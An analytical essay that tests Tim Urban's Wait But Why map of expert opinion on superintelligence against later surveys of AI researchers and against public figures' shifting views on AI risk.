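Urban doesn't put himself on Anxious Avenue in his prose, although a common retelling says he does. Near the end of the essay, he writes that all he wants is for humanity to take its time and be extremely cautious, because nothing matters as much as getting this right. Then he thinks about not dying, and humanity's art and music start to seem less precious to him. He adds that the millions of future people don't exist yet, and that it would be "a massive bummer" if someone cured death just after he died. He says he spent a month flip-flopping between the two moods. Earlier in the essay, he admits that he badly wants Kurzweil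 to be right.

Urban's estimate of the odds doesn't seem to change, but he shifts between considering humanity's interests and his own. Goertzel praised Bostrom for separating these: whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300 may matter little to humanity, but it matters a lot to someone who expects to be alive only for the earlier date. Suppose, to invent some figures, that waiting a century would raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 90%. Waiting would be much better for humanity, but for an adult who will be dead by then, it would cut the chance of living to see the good outcome from 60% to zero. So someone can believe everything that people on Anxious Avenue believe and still be tempted to hurry.

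Later interviews don't settle the matter either. In an interview with Y Combinator (2018), Urban said that when people ask for his stance on AI, he describes two people's views and says that one seems a little more credible to him, "but who knows?" He didn't say which one, but he described technology as a god that will turn out wonderful or terrible depending on what people do now, and he wanted AI safety to become the most admired career a clever person could choose.

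The podcaster Tim Ferriss (2018), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, asked Urban whether AI is an existential threat. Urban said that he wasn't an expert but knew what the experts thought. He described a superintelligence that could easily cure disease and end poverty, or could destroy people much as builders destroy an anthill in their way, and he regretted that most of the money was going into development instead of safety. He didn't place himself on the map in that interview or in the talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported.

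These beliefs fit Urban's own definition of Anxious Avenue. Placing him there is a reader's reasonable interpretation, but it shouldn't be reported as his own.

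## Does the sorting fit the people and the experts?

Urban's claim that more than three quarters of the experts fell into Confident Corner or Anxious Avenue is based on his own reading, and he gives no count. On Wait But Why, he writes that he came across dozens of opinions and quickly noticed where most of them lay. He doesn't list the people, define an expert, or say how he treated someone who gave a date but no view of the outcome. Nobody else can repeat the exercise, so the figure is best read as an impression.

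Urban also guesses that for every expert who fervently believes Kurzweil, about three think he is way off. The two remarks are compatible only if Anxious Avenue is much larger than Confident Corner. If Confident Corner consists of Kurzweil's fervent supporters, it holds at most a quarter of the experts, and Anxious Avenue must hold more than half. The gap could be smaller if, as seems likely, some people on Confident Corner share Kurzweil's confidence but not most of his predictions.

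The bigger problem is that Urban's reading would have included few people who find Kurzweil's vision silly, however many there are, because they seldom write books about it. Muehlhauser thought most AI scientists would find that vision obviously impossible. People who think so belong in neither camp, because both camps take an extremely good outcome seriously. If Muehlhauser was right, the three-quarters figure can't describe AI scientists in general, although it may describe people who write and speak about superintelligence.

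One defence of the chart is that it was a teaching device, meant to draw in readers who had never thought about the subject. Some knowledgeable readers judged the essay that way. Paul Torek, commenting under Muehlhauser's reply, agreed with the corrections but thought the essay was still better than almost anything else most of its readers would see online. Another commenter, Lyle Cantor, was less satisfied and wrote his own introduction. The teaching defence justifies the layout, since a few named places are easier to remember than dozens of opinions, but it doesn't justify the fraction, which is a factual claim about experts that wasn't needed to teach the subject.

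### Worrying about a risk and expecting the worst

Urban calls the people on Anxious Avenue "a little worried". Muehlhauser reported that many of them put the likelihood of extinction in a range that went up to 85%. "A little worried" is an odd description of someone at the top of that range, who belongs near Panicked Prairie or Hopeless Hills.

Neither name fits, though. Muehlhauser explained that these people think humanity rises to the challenge in a small minority of possible worlds, and many of them were working to bring one of those worlds about. Urban's place names combine a forecast with a mood, but someone can expect the worst without being panicked or resigned.

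The opposite case is the researcher who was 65% optimistic but still wanted a large research effort. He pointed out that people already study the worst cases of global warming, which he considered a much smaller problem, decades in advance. He disagreed a lot with the pessimists about the odds but wanted much the same research.

Muehlhauser quoted an analogy from Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading AI textbook. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people wouldn't just reply that they would leave the lights on. They would have reason to worry even if nobody knew whether the aliens were hostile, so worry about AI is poor evidence that someone expects a disaster.

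### What AI researchers answered in 2023

A far larger collection of opinions than Urban's now exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Selecting people by publication avoids the main weakness of the survey Urban used, which polled people at a meeting about AGI. A preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of those contacted took part. That is normal for a survey of this size, but those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

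Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Extinction was the example given of an extremely bad outcome. Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

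About a third of the whole sample (48% of 68%) therefore expected things to go well but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Another 35% were optimists who gave it less than 5%. Confident Corner's share is at most roughly that 35%, and probably much smaller, because its members also expect superintelligence fairly soon and are convinced that it will be wonderful, while the 35% includes people who think AI will be only mildly useful.

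The size of Anxious Avenue depends on how likely an outcome must be to count as "plausible," and Urban never set a threshold. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which supports Urban's sense that hope and fear often go together. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and only about one in ten gave it at least 25%. Depending on the threshold, Anxious Avenue could hold most of the field or a small minority of it.

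Many researchers seem to expect something less dramatic than either camp does. The median respondent gave 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, which suggests that many thought one of the three milder results was most likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 52% were somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up and 20% were extremely optimistic. The majority answer, "somewhat optimistic", doesn't clearly fit either excitement or dread. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues concluded that a single axis from optimism to pessimism can't represent views like these.

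Like Muehlhauser's optimist, many researchers expected a good outcome and also wanted more safety work. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 of the respondents about research aimed at reducing AI's risks, and 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority. If those people were typical of the sample, in which 68% expected a good outcome, at least 38% of researchers held both views, because the two shares add up to 138%. Muehlhauser's view of the wider field also has some support. Of 671 respondents, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

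Answers on timing are even harder to place on Urban's chart, because a researcher's height on it would depend partly on how the question was asked. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2116. The form of the question mattered too. Respondents who gave the year by which the chance would reach 50% put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put them 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference came from the wording.

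These answers are also three years old, and expectations have changed. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031. Knowing about AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The superforecasters were confident that humanity would survive AI, but they may not have expected AI to cure death.

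### Where the named people stand now

Kurzweil's view has hardly changed. Worth, a business magazine, reported from a 2026 conference in San Francisco that he has scheduled a book called *AGI Is Here!* for January 2029, his date for AGI. He said people argued in 1999 about whether AGI would happen and now argue about whether it will be good for people. He said the positive things are "going to overcome" the negative ones.

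Kurzweil relies on a merger between humans and AI to give AGI human values. But he expects tiny robots to connect human brains to computers by the late 2030s, so AGI would exist for most of a decade before the merger. Other futurists have become gloomier, and Bloomberg Law's book review *The World According to AI's Loudest Doomers* (2025) used Kurzweil as its example of an optimism that Silicon Valley's most influential futurists no longer promote.

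Bill Gates has changed his position more than once since Urban quoted his worry in 2015. Fortune reported in July 2023 that he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. By August 2026 he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes his warning, from an essay published that week, that people could lose control of more powerful models.

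In *Bill Gates on the "Turbulent AI Era"*, a law firm's podcast, Forrest and Caravello discussed an essay by Gates and noted that he would back a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide. Gates wrote that AI will be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. His view resembles Anxious Avenue in having two extremes and no certainty about which will come, but the extremes are different. Much of the essay is about lost jobs, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI's effect on people's relationships. Gates would consider mass unemployment and deep inequality a terrible result, but it would be far less severe than extinction, so it is hard to say how far left it belongs.

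Elon Musk now builds the technology he warned about, as head of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the rival AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. About an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, count Musk among those who backed the direction of Amodei's plan, and note that there were still no new laws eleven weeks later.

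Someone can build AI and also fear it. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them, and someone who believes that may feel obliged to keep building. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, suggested a less flattering explanation when he called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. His suspicion doesn't show that Musk is insincere, but a worried remark from someone who sells AI is harder to interpret than the same remark from an outsider.

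Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest case of someone who no longer fits the camp Urban gave him, that of people who find both extremes plausible. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that this book and another work from that year assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. Yudkowsky may never have fit the camp, since in 2017 Muehlhauser gave him as an example of someone very pessimistic about making advanced AI safe.

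The book's title is conditional, though, and Yudkowsky's remaining hope is that nobody builds superintelligence. The chart can't show this hope, because horizontal position describes how superintelligence turns out once it exists. Vertical position doesn't show it either, because Dreyfus said "never" as a prediction, whereas Yudkowsky wants "never", or at least "not now", as a policy.

### Good for whom

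Larry Page poses a different difficulty for the sorting. In October 2025 David A. Price wrote in the Wall Street Journal about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics", who don't much mind if AI replaces humanity. Landymore summarised the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* and suggested that Page may be one of them. The evidence comes from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This rests on one man's memory, and Page, as quoted, didn't quite say that people should disappear.

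Richard Sutton, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, was more explicit. He told Price that there is nothing sacred about humankind, and that it would be OK for people to go if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier said that few people hold such views but that they have great influence.

Suppose Sutton and Yudkowsky both predicted that machines would replace humanity in 2040. Sutton might call that acceptable and Yudkowsky might call it the worst possible outcome, so they could stand on opposite sides of the chart while agreeing about the facts. Urban settles the matter by defining the good side of his balance beam as the survival of humanity, which would put Sutton's scenario on the far left even if Sutton welcomed it. That definition still leaves some doubt about who counts as human. Kurzweil considers the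 entirely artificial people he envisions a triumph for humanity, but someone else might describe the same future as the replacement of humanity.

### A sceptic who is still worried

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, rejects the question behind the chart. He wrote in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or even whether it is possible, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

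Urban could put Newport high up with the people who say "much later" or "never", but Newport's horizontal position would mean very little. He doesn't belong with the neutrals, because he thinks there may be no superintelligence to have any effect. He isn't relaxed about AI either. As his title indicates, he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence can do harm even if it fails, and Urban's chart shows only how superintelligence itself turns out.

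His denial is probably too confident. He dismisses the idea that AI will design better AI as a trope from the 1960s, but an old idea can still be true. Language models have also begun to find things that experts had missed. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Anthropic models discovered an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although it needs an impractical amount of computing power. This is a long way from inventing a superintelligence, but it makes it harder to assume that language models can't supply any of the missing ideas.

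### Later ways of sorting

More recent schemes tend to sort people by what they want done. The 2025 podcast *The Last Invention* divides them into doomers, who want to stop, accelerationists, who want to go faster, and scouts, who want the world to prepare. Worth divides the optimists in a similar way, calling Kurzweil an accelerationist and contrasting him with the former US vice president Al Gore, who agrees that AI is improving exponentially but wants governments and the public to decide what it is for. Since neither man expects doom, Urban's chart might put them close together and hide the disagreement that matters most for policy.

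Sorting by policy also groups people whose forecasts would separate them. Muehlhauser's 65% optimist and some of his pessimists could all be scouts. But the labels no longer show how likely anyone thinks a disaster is, or when they expect AGI. Newport is no easier to place, because he sees no superintelligence to prepare for. Musk is as hard to place as he was on Urban's chart, because he is racing to build more powerful AI while agreeing that everyone should slow down.
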